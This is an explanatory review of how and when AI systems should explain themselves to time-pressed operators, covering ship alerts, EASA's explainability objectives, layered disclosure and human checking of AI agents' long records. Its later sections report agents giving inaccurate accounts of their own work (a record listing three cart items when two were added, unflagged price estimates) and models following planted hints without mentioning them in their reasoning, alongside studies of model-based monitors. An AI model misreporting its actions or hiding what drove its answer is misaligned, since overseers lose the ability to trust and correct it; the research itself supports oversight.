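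This method leaves out every disadvantage of the proposal because it considers only the criteria on which the proposal does better. In this example, the officer can see from the map that the ship would leave its course. But the officer might miss a less visible disadvantage, and a supervisor who has to accept or reject the turn needs to know about the disadvantages as much as the benefits.

The officer also needs the explanation before the ship turns. The program therefore simulates the movements of all the ships in steps of five seconds and plans again after each step. It produces the explanation when the simulated ship first departs from its course, before the real ship reaches that point. The boat in the study can cover about 175 metres in ten seconds at 34 knots. Simulating further ahead gives the officer more time but makes the prediction less reliable. If another ship unexpectedly changes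 course, the officer may have spent time reading about a turn that the ship won't make.

Four experienced officers each watched videos of four encounters and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. All four accepted it in both encounters with a single ship, but three declined it when two ships approached head-on. Those three wanted to contact the other ships and then make a different manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The explanations couldn't have changed their minds, because the planning program could not negotiate with other ships.

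The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the program but disagreed about how they affected speed. One paid little attention to them in the first encounter because the map clearly showed the planned path. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The officers' ratings suggested that reading explanations was extra work, and their views on when explanations should appear were mixed. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request or only in complex encounters.

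These are the opinions of four participants, which are worth following up but are not measurements. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, and they never supervised the ship without explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations speed up or improve decisions. Asking for an explanation also takes time, and officers have the least time when they face three ships at once, which is also when an explanation would help them most.

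### Seeing the AI's advice first

Operators can save time by looking at the AI's advice before they think about the problem, but they may then rely on it too much. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2023) compared ways of showing advice to people solving logic puzzles. Some saw the AI's answer from the start. Others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. A third group had a mixture of the two.

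Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice from the start became significantly faster than those who saw it later and those who had no AI. In some conditions, they were also just as accurate. Whether and when it was best to show the advice also depended on the person, because people who tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong used the advice differently from those who didn't.

Answering first may protect people from being swayed, as it seemed to in the apartment experiments. It also takes time, so its value depends on how bad a mistake would be.

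Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds per alert when the AI's advice comes first and gets 80% of the decisions right. Giving an opinion first takes 30 seconds but raises this to 90%. In ten minutes, the results would be:

| | Advice first | Own opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts handled | 30 | 20 |
| Right decisions | 24 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions | 6 | 2 |

Showing the advice first leads to six more right decisions and four more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong decision does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. This calculation treats the ten unanswered alerts as harmless, but speed would matter more if some of them concerned ships about to escape.

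The puzzles let Swaroop and colleagues measure accuracy and time precisely, but solving them doesn't require skill at recognizing ships or aircraft. An expert may form an opinion within a second or two of seeing the screen, so answering before seeing the advice might take very little extra time. The study also varied when people saw the advice but didn't vary the length of the explanation. It does show that results from unhurried experiments may not hold under time pressure.

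### Before or after the action

A machine that acts by itself can explain an action before or after taking it. Du and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, had 32 people ride in a simulated automated car. On different rides, the car explained nothing, explained each action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it and then asked for permission to act.

People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it did so afterwards. Average trust across the two kinds of explanation was not significantly different from trust with no explanation, so explaining was not enough by itself. People also preferred the car that asked for permission to one that explained nothing or explained afterwards. None of these behaviours had a clear effect on people's anxiety or workload.

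Timing may explain why earlier studies disagree. Du and colleagues point out that three studies in which explanations increased trust gave them before the car acted, while one that found no increase gave them afterwards. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, lists perceived risk, cultural background, the correctness of the explanation and driving difficulty among the other factors that have influenced how people judge a car's explanations.

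The study measured trust, not whether drivers relied on the car appropriately. Whatever its effect on trust, an advance explanation gives the driver a chance to stop an action that is about to go wrong, provided the car starts speaking early enough. At the 183 words per minute that Brysbaert's review gives for reading aloud, a 12-word explanation would take about four seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 110 metres in that time, before the driver has begun to react. In an emergency, the car should therefore brake before explaining why.

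### EASA's five objectives

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers many of these questions in five objectives for companies that want approval for an AI system:

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-13 | Choose the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised |
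| EXP-15 | Choose when explanations are available, given the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the operation |
| EXP-16 | Let users ask for an explanation or for more detail |
| EXP-17 | Make sure that each explanation is valid |

EASA calls for concise explanations in urgent situations under EXP-13 and allows more detailed ones when workload is low. It warns that too much detail takes effort to process, while too little can leave the user unable to understand what the system is doing. It expects experienced users to need less detail than novices.

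EASA's advice on trust is more questionable. It says that users who trust a system might accept less detail, while those who don't might ask for more. This may accurately describe what people want, but designing explanations around it would be risky. An operator who has seen 200 correct ship alerts in a row may be happy with the one-sentence explanation, but would be the least likely to notice an outdated zone map.

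For EXP-14, EASA describes three ways to set the level of detail. The designer can choose a default, users can set their own preference in advance, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits fixed by the designer. The first two take none of the operator's time during an emergency. The third could shorten explanations when traffic is heavy, but operators would have to get used to a display that changes when they are busiest.

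EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover when a system should explain its actions. EASA would have a system explain beforehand any action that affects how the crew conducts the flight. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the pilots first, because the aircraft will handle differently and the change could startle them. Information about long-term strategy can come during the action. Explanations can come afterwards if the user asks for them, or if the situation was too urgent for an explanation to help at the time.

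EASA therefore recommends a concise explanation for urgent situations in one passage and no explanation in another. Designers can choose between them by comparing the total time needed for computing, reading and deciding with the time the operator has. An operator with 20 seconds has time for the one-sentence explanation of the ship alert. If the operator has only 5 seconds, the system should show just the alert and give the reason later.

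Operators can also receive some of the explanation before the operation. EASA calls this "latent explainability", meaning that users learn during training how a system reasons and can then work out for themselves why it acts as it does. Training takes hours, but an operator who already knows the ship monitor's four rules needs only the facts of the case during the 20 seconds.

EXP-17 is the shortest of the five objectives and the only one for which EASA suggests no way of complying. This gap is significant because shortening an explanation to save time can make it misleading. A company could check an explanation's validity by changing the facts it names and seeing whether the system's output changes as the explanation implies.

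EASA also expects more explanation from systems that have more authority. A display that only highlights nearby aircraft needs no special explanations, but one that recommends an alternative airport does. The hardest case may be a person on the ground who manages several drones and intervenes only when necessary. This person hasn't been following each flight closely, so in an emergency they need more background information when they have the least time to read it.

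### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is guidance that companies can use to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. EASA published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The proposal keeps the concept paper's focus on AI that assists people or works with them in a team, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. Explainability and human oversight are still among its main elements, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have. The biggest change is in legal form, as guidance written for machine learning projects would become a general framework for trustworthy AI in every part of aviation.

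EASA plans a second proposal to connect that framework to the existing rules for each field. The terms of reference list the regulations on air traffic controllers' licences, drone traffic services and airports among those affected. A requirement about how quickly a controller must be able to absorb an explanation would fit better in those field-specific rules than in a framework that also has to cover aircraft maintenance.

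The public could comment on the first proposal until March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA's consultation on the next version of the concept paper closed on 12 August.

Developers are building systems before the rules are final. One system that EASA showed at a September conference helps pilots organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain, and its maker says the crew can trace its reasoning. The five objectives contain no limits in seconds or words, so makers have to set their own, as the Alicante team did, and test whether pilots and controllers can keep to them on a busy day.

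## Giving detail in layers and on request

An operator with 20 seconds and an investigator with a week can use the same explanation if the system shows a short version first and keeps the rest a click away. Designers call this progressive disclosure. They began using it in the 1980s to keep advanced controls out of beginners' way, and Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, writes that it helps beginners learn faster and make fewer errors, while experts need only one extra click. Hiding part of an explanation is riskier than hiding advanced settings, which beginners can usually do without. An operator who never finds the date of the zone map may send a patrol boat to an innocent ship.

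### Linking each statement to the record

The first layer of the ship alert could be the 13-word sentence "The system flagged the ship because it was fishing in a closed area", with "fishing" and "in a closed area" as links. Clicking on "in a closed area" would open the four lines of the full record that support it: the position, the zone map, the date and the inference that combines them. The operator could read those 37 words in about 9 seconds, compared with 24 for the whole record. With 3 seconds for computing, 3 for reading the sentence and 5 for deciding, the total would be 20 seconds, which is all the time the operator has. An investigator could click again to see the map and the date of its last update.

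Without the links, a reader who doubts a statement has to search the record for the lines it is based on. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring research papers, therefore makes it a design goal to keep a visible path from every claim to the study's sample, statistics and original sentence. *ReTrace* (2025) shows language models' long written reasoning in layers. Readers first see the main phases, then summaries of each phase's parts, and finally the raw steps.

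Links to evidence can make people more critical of AI answers, but some people hardly use them. Participants in *PaperTrail* (2026) used a tool that links claims in an AI's answers about research to their evidence. They examined the answers more critically than with a baseline tool, but rated the tool significantly less usable, perhaps because they had little time to get used to it. They clicked an average of 12.5 times, versus 8.3 with the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.137). The standard deviation was 15 clicks, so a few people probably did much of the clicking.

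Adding more layers can also make an explanation slower to use. *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (2026) describes a screen reader that groups the contents of a phone app, so that users can skip a whole group after hearing a short summary. Users had fewer items to consider at each level, but they had to make more decisions about where to go next. Two links are probably enough for the ship alert. If each of the six facts had its own layer, going through the layers would take longer than reading the facts in a list.

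### Who chooses the amount of detail

A system can release detail in four ways, which differ in who makes the choice and what the system has to know:

| Method | Who chooses | What the system needs to know about the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | The designer | What most readers in that role need first |
| Detail on request | The reader, each time | Nothing in advance |
| Settings | The reader, in advance | The reader's preference, and whether it still suits the task |
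| Automatic adaptation | The system | The reader's knowledge, task and available time, or signs of them |

Giving detail in fixed steps depends on the designer's guess about what matters. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) wrote 36 questions and answers about an Austrian system for predicting whether job-seekers would find work, and sorted them by subject and level of detail. They gave this material to 43 people, who had to decide whether a public employment agency should use the system. Some participants found the most critical information in the third level. Schmude and colleagues acknowledge that assigning information to levels is subjective.

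Detail on request avoids this guess, but readers have to know there is something to ask for. It can also be hard for them to know when to stop asking. *Q&A or Document-Based?* (2026) compared two ways for screen reader users to explore a set of documents, either by opening them or by asking questions. Eight participants found it harder to judge how much information there was when they asked questions than when they opened the documents. One wondered what to do when the system was "eventually gonna run out of information about this one thing". A chatbot that explains ship alerts could show how much of the available detail the reader has seen, such as "4 of 10 lines read".

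A setting for the level of detail suits people who do the same job every day, but it can stay in place after it stops being useful. An operator who chooses one-sentence explanations on a busy day may forget to change back. EASA's objectives call for both adjustable detail and detail on request, and a system can easily offer both.

Designers can also combine methods. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that warns people when a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. In early tests, people found layered warnings easier to understand, but they engaged less when opening a warning took more effort. The final design shows everyone one warning, after a delay so they can read the chatbot's message, and makes the later explanations optional.

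### Depth and disclosure in one experiment

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested whether showing information in steps makes long explanations easier to handle. The explanations described the data used to train an AI system, including how its makers collected the data and what they intended it for. The four versions were either summarized or detailed, and appeared either all at once or in steps. After reading about a tool that recommends real estate, the 32 participants rated their workload and wrote a critique of the system.

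The published results and the account on Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, disagree on important points:

| | Published papers | Project page |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of steps on workload | No reliable reduction | Detailed explanations in steps felt about as demanding as summaries |
| Version people preferred | Detailed | Summary |
| Critiques | Accuracy was a poor guide to understanding | Best with detailed explanations in steps |

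The published papers report that detailed explanations increased workload but also increased perceived trust, fairness, understanding and learning. Steps improved only how much people felt they had learned. The project page gives a simpler account, in which people like summaries but reason better with detail, and steps remove the extra effort. The papers deserve more weight because both researchers wrote them and the conference's reviewers checked the main one.

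The extra workload of the detailed explanations was tolerable, with an average rating of 3.5 on a seven-point scale in Anik and Bunt's *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026). Anik and Bunt are more worried that participants overestimated their understanding of the system, since they overlooked parts of the explanations. Participants' critiques couldn't show whether they had, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. In an earlier study with 39 people, Anik and Bunt had also found that presenting the facts as a story or as questions and answers changed the accuracy of people's critiques.

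According to the project page, each participant saw one version, which makes eight people per group. These are the smallest true differences that such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

| Comparison | People | Smallest difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed with summary | 16 and 16 | 1.0 |
| One version with another | 8 and 8 | 1.5 |
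| Whether steps help more with detailed explanations than with summaries | All four groups of 8 | 2.0 |

In the apartment experiment, even the large effect of showing two weights was only about 0.9 standard deviations. A comparison of two groups of eight would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

Small groups provide even weaker evidence that two versions are equally demanding. If two groups of eight reported the same average workload, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about one standard deviation in each direction. The study therefore can't establish that detailed explanations in steps are as easy as summaries, and it can't rule out that steps help a little. It is better evidence about detail than about steps, especially if participants compared both levels of detail, as the reported preference suggests. Comparing each person's own ratings is more precise than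 comparing different people's.

### Readers who never open the next layer

All of this depends on people opening the layers. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) recorded how often students opened them in a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm. The program gives hints when it predicts that a student is learning poorly, and a button leads to as many as six pages about why and how it chose the hint.

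Of the 30 students who received hints and had the button, 24 used it at least once. Those 24 opened explanations for about three-quarters of their hints and looked at an average of 2.8 of the six pages. The first two pages received about two-thirds of all visits. Nobody opened the deepest page, which explained how the program had ranked the possible hints. The six students who never used the button thought the hint was clear enough or hadn't wanted it.

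These students had volunteered for a study, and the researchers had shown them the button, so the figures may be higher than in ordinary use. Students' average reading times per hint ranged from under a second to 140 seconds. Students who scored higher on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, spent longer on the explanations.

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tried to reach students who were less likely to read the explanations, so they recruited people with low need for cognition and low conscientiousness. One group had the original button, and the other saw the first page of the explanation automatically with each hint.

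When students had to press a button to see an explanation, 7 of 16 opened one and only 3 went past the first page. When the first page appeared automatically, 14 of 20 went on to other pages. Three of the nine students who never used the button hadn't noticed it, so showing the page automatically partly solved a visibility problem. But students looked at the page for less time as it was repeated, from about 5 to 40 seconds the first few times to 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on.

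The students who saw the page automatically also learned much more. On average, they achieved 70% of the possible improvement between two tests, compared with 20% for the other group. This gap is surprisingly large for pages that explain the hints but not the algorithm. In the earlier study, students without any explanations had achieved 45%, though Conati and colleagues hadn't selected them for low scores on the two traits. The study needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

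The study also doesn't show that personalisation works, because everyone in it had the same two traits and the researchers chose the display for them in advance. Showing the first page automatically might have helped other students just as much, in which case the program could do so for everyone without knowing anything about their personalities.

### A first layer that misleads

Readers who stop at the first layer may guess the rest. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in a paper also called *Progressive Disclosure*, studied this with the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It adds up weights for individual words and ignores context, and its ratings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

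In the first study, 74 people wrote about emotional experiences with two versions of the program. One showed only a gauge with the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word according to its weight. Before trying them, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, exactly half preferred each version, and people trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although workload scores did not differ between the versions.

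Some people liked the gauge because they misunderstood it. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred it thought it was based on everything they had written, but it used the same word weights as the other version. The coloured words let people see errors that were not visible in the gauge. For example, one participant expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant.

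Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with a simple display that hides possible errors, so that people can form a rough idea of how the system works. A button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" would then reveal first a sentence about the method, then the most influential words, then the remaining words, and finally details of the data and the model. They based this sequence on interviews and didn't test it.

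The sequence is sensible, but hiding errors is a bad reason to use it. Someone who never presses the button keeps an inflated opinion of the system, and those who trust it most have the least reason to press. This matters little for a mood gauge, and Springer and Whittaker note that errors in their study had few consequences. For a ship alert, the first layer should include anything likely to change the operator's decision. "Flagged for fishing in a closed area (zone map two years old)" still takes only about three seconds to read.

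*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar danger with summaries of AI agents' actions, which are quicker to read but can encourage people to rely on the agent too much.

### Layers that disagree

Two accurate layers can appear to contradict each other. In Springer and Whittaker's second study, 4 of 12 people thought that the coloured words didn't match the overall rating. One saw mostly green (positive) words but a slightly negative total, and eventually worked out that some words counted more than others. For example, if five green words add 1 point each and "upset" subtracts 7, the total is −2. Showing each word's weight would have made this clear from the start.

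Other contradictions between layers are real. A language model could write the first layer from a list of feature scores in the second. If it reversed a feature's effect, as GPT-4o mini often did in the tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues, only readers who opened the second layer would find the contradiction.

Software can avoid this by producing every layer from the same record and checking the text against that record. The software also has to update the layers together. If someone corrects the zone map and the software regenerates only the detailed layer, the one-sentence explanation will still put the ship in a closed area.

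### Systems that misjudge the reader

Adapting explanations automatically adds the risk of misjudging the person. Bahel and colleagues' program asked students to reconsider if they closed the explanation in under 27 seconds, the median time that students with a high need for cognition had spent on it in the earlier study. Ten students saw this message and seven dismissed it. Four of those seven had spent longer than 27 seconds on the explanations for previous hints. The program treated them as careless, but they were probably quick because they knew the material.

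Personality is a particularly weak basis for adapting explanations. Conati and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations on learning, but with explanations, less conscientious students seemed to learn more and more conscientious students less. Their suggestion that a program might even withdraw explanations from conscientious students needs stronger evidence. They tested 11 traits, and if none had any effect, there would still be about a 43% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹¹, treating the tests as independent). The analysis also left out the six students who never opened an explanation, so the two groups were no longer fully randomized.

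Some systems could instead adapt to the reader's mood. *Designing Adaptive Explainable Interfaces for Agentic Health Assistants* (2026), a master's thesis from Delft, proposes a "Question Moderator" that sets the starting level of detail according to the user's emotional state, such as anxiety, and what they want to know. But one anxious patient may want a short, calm answer while another wants every test result, and the software may be unable to tell them apart. A user's role is easier to establish than their mood, and it can also affect how much detail they want. Bahel and colleagues cite a study of a system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations than clinicians did.

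Misjudging how much detail someone needs does less harm if the system adapts only the layer it opens first. Suppose 20 of 100 operators need the detailed version, and the software judges each person correctly 80% of the time. It will start 16 of those 20 on the detailed version, along with 16 of the 80 who don't need it, and start the other 4 on the short version. Those 4 can still get the details if they are one click away, but if the software has removed them, the operators may not even know that anything is missing.

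## Checking the long records left by AI agents

Someone who doubts the ship alert has at most ten lines to check, but an AI agent can leave a record of hundreds or thousands of lines. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by itself in many steps, such as searching websites, editing files or running code. Its user often does something else while it runs and looks at the record only when the work is finished.

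### What the user sees

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser. Its record starts with a plan, which the user can edit before the agent begins, followed by a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, and the final answer. A second panel holds screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one. Every line is in plain language, unlike a neural network's activations, so the main obstacle to checking the record is its length.

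In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents in their work. The participants' typical runs lasted from five minutes to more than 19 hours, and making sense of the results took them between half an hour and more than two hours. One participant found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000.

Checking can take longer than the work itself. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, collected 850 recordings of people doing computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps per task. The recordings total 166 hours, about 12 minutes each. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking whether each one matched a slightly different instruction. That is exactly 15 minutes per recording, so the total may be based on allotted time rather than measured time.

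Agents' records can be too long to read in full. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts marked the errors in 148 of them. The records averaged about 287,000 tokens for agents that searched for information and 617,000 for agents that fixed software. The experts took 30 to 40 minutes per record and found an average of 5.68 errors in each. At 238 words per minute, a person can read about 9,500 words in 40 minutes. Even if a token were only half a word, that would be less than a tenth of an average record, so the experts must have skipped most of the text.

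### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser or try again.

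Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza task, 5 of 10 for the recipe task and 10 of 12 for the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed that.

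The record itself can be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

These figures show that a detailed record and several ways to intervene weren't enough to get the right answer. They don't measure how often people overlook errors, because the agent made the original mistakes and some people who saw one couldn't fix it.

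### Why a reasonable process can hide a mistake

Suppose day tickets for the family cost $110 per visit and annual passes cost $270. Four visits would cost $440, so the passes save $170. If the agent guesses a youth price $5 too low, it will report a saving of $150. The summary "looked up the prices, multiplied the day tickets by four and subtracted the cost of the passes" would sound equally sensible in both cases. It only lists the agent's steps, so it doesn't reveal a mistake in how the agent carried one of them out.

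Lù and colleagues describe a 115-step recording in which the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported it as requested. A summary that called the pentagon "the accent shape" would hide the error, and nearly all the other steps would look right to someone who checked them.

A full list of the agent's steps would include the faulty one, but finding it takes time. At ten seconds per step, a reader would need about 20 minutes to check 121 steps. If one step is faulty and the reader wrongly suspects 2% of the others, the reader will also have two or three false leads to check. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAJDEBUG* that the evidence needed to judge a step may be scattered across distant parts of the record, and that an error may be harmless or the agent may have repaired it later. A reader who finds an error therefore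 still has to work out whether it affected the result.

### Three shorter displays

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three displays by hand:

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The **citation** display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots.
- The **specification** listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests.

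Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong. They could always open the full record.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Consistent with this, people did worst on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which concentrated on the process. But judging from the percentages, the flowchart and the specification differed by only six judgements out of 23, and each display came with different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones.

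Some people felt lost with the specification because it didn't show the order of events. They went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. On average, participants liked the full record least but ranked it best for checking an answer.

### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

The final design kept the full record and added a specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A symbol showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new design. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

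Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

| | Ordinary record | New design | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (about −1.5 to 0.1) |
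| Confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new design seems to have saved people about 40 seconds when they found an error, but it didn't help them find more errors. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary record.

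The increase in misplaced confidence is the most worrying result, and the only one of the four whose interval excludes zero, though barely. The symbols may have contributed to it, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. With only 12 people, all familiar with agents, the study can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Participants could also look things up themselves, which may have made the two displays more alike than they would be for a user in a hurry.

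### Listing assumptions instead of steps

A list of the agent's assumptions is probably more useful than a list of ticked requirements. A tick only repeats the agent's conclusion, while "estimated the youth price because the site didn't list it" gives the user something to check. An agent investigating ship alerts could state that it assumed the zone map was current. Participants praised the lists of assumptions, but two suspected that a short or empty list meant something was missing. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the most dangerous assumptions may be ones that nobody has noticed.

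Suh and colleagues went further and showed the options an agent had considered and dropped. Their tool, Atlas, draws a run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and shows the reasons it recorded. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and another with a chat log and a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments.

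The log also contained the abandoned directions, but participants had trouble finding them. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the log. Median workload, out of 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the log. Eight participants treated the abandoned directions as ideas for what to try next.

These are strong results for ease of use, but the study measured only what people reported, not whether they caught mistakes. Given the third Magentic-UI study, it would be unwise to assume that favorable reports mean people caught more mistakes.

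### Raw reasoning and summaries

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers tend to find this reasoning hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people the reasoning behind five answers in one of four formats, with 25 people per format. On five-point scales, people who read the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model rated their understanding at 3.46 and the mental demand at 4.65, compared with 4.55 and 2.87 for those who read summaries of under 100 words. In a study with 18 people, *ReTrace* similarly found that its layered displays improved comprehension and felt like less work than raw reasoning.

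Preference and accuracy came apart when people had to find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people the same problems with reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the texts. Three of the formats compare like this:

| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Located the error | Saw an error in a correct text |
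|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Plain steps did best, although slightly more people preferred to see a plan first. Each person judged only one text per format in this part of the study, so a handful of people account for the differences in false alarms. The texts also averaged only about four steps. The result supports simple layouts, but it doesn't show that people can find errors in thousands of words of raw reasoning.

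Summaries carry a particular risk because they leave things out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured how often people missed a fault in a model's reasoning and still trusted the model or agreed with it. This happened in 35–42% of cases when the reasoning omitted something, compared with 11–14% when it contained a contradiction and 9–12% when it contained an invented fact.

### Reasoning that didn't produce the answer

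Even someone who reads all the raw reasoning may not learn why the model gave its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers put a hint in the question, such as an expert's supposed opinion. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Du and colleagues also measured how much each step of the reasoning mattered. They stopped a model before and after a step, let it finish 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

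importance of a step = share of same answers after it − share before it

In one geometry problem, the model looked for its own mistakes in two steps that read almost alike, but one made no difference to the share and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. In one set of responses to maths problems, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the share by more than ten percentage points. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text, especially in responses that ended in a correct answer.

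A hint made the reasoning even less informative. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, 58% of a model's responses contained at least one step that mattered, but only 15% did when the question included a hint. With the hint, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

These models had only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the much larger models behind most agents. The warning about reading too much into the text still holds. Attribution graphs can sometimes reveal the model's actual steps, but each graph covers only one token. A summary can't repair unsound reasoning and may make it worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output, which is a reason to keep the raw text for investigators even if users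 see only a summary.

An agent's actions are easier to verify than its reasons. For example, anyone can count the items in a shopping cart without relying on the agent's account. A user with five minutes would therefore do better to check the most important actions against screenshots or files than to read the agent's reasons for them.

### Having another model read the record

A language model can read a long record much faster than a person, but models did poorly at identifying errors in early tests. In tests by Deshpande and colleagues in 2025, the best model got both the type and the location of errors right only 11% of the time, and models did worse on longer records. Some records were too long for the models to process.

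Newer models are much better at the simpler question of whether a task succeeded. Lù and colleagues tested this with 528 difficult cases, in which the work usually looked competent but didn't match the instruction. The last two columns of this table apply their results to an imagined 100 runs, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, with a person checking every run that the model rejects:

| Reviewing model | Right runs accepted | Wrong runs rejected | Runs left for a person | Wrong runs missed |
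|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, opening parts of the record | 71.8% | 90.0% | 41 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, opening parts of the record | 76.7% | 75.4% | 34 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole record | 93.8% | 61.5% | 17 | 8 |

At 15 minutes per check, GPT-5.5 would reduce the person's work from 25 hours to about 10, and Qwen would reduce it to about 4 but miss four times as many wrong runs. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for an agent that makes payments, while Qwen might be good enough for one that collects recipes. Lù and colleagues chose these cases because three other models often got them wrong, so ordinary runs should be easier. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

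A reviewing model's accuracy also depends on how much of the record it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, but it flagged matching runs without faults at the same rate, because their requests and replies were identical. When the same model checked every step, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of 100 clean runs. Real records are messier than this simulation, but the comparison is a good reason not to let a model approve an agent's work from its final answer alone.

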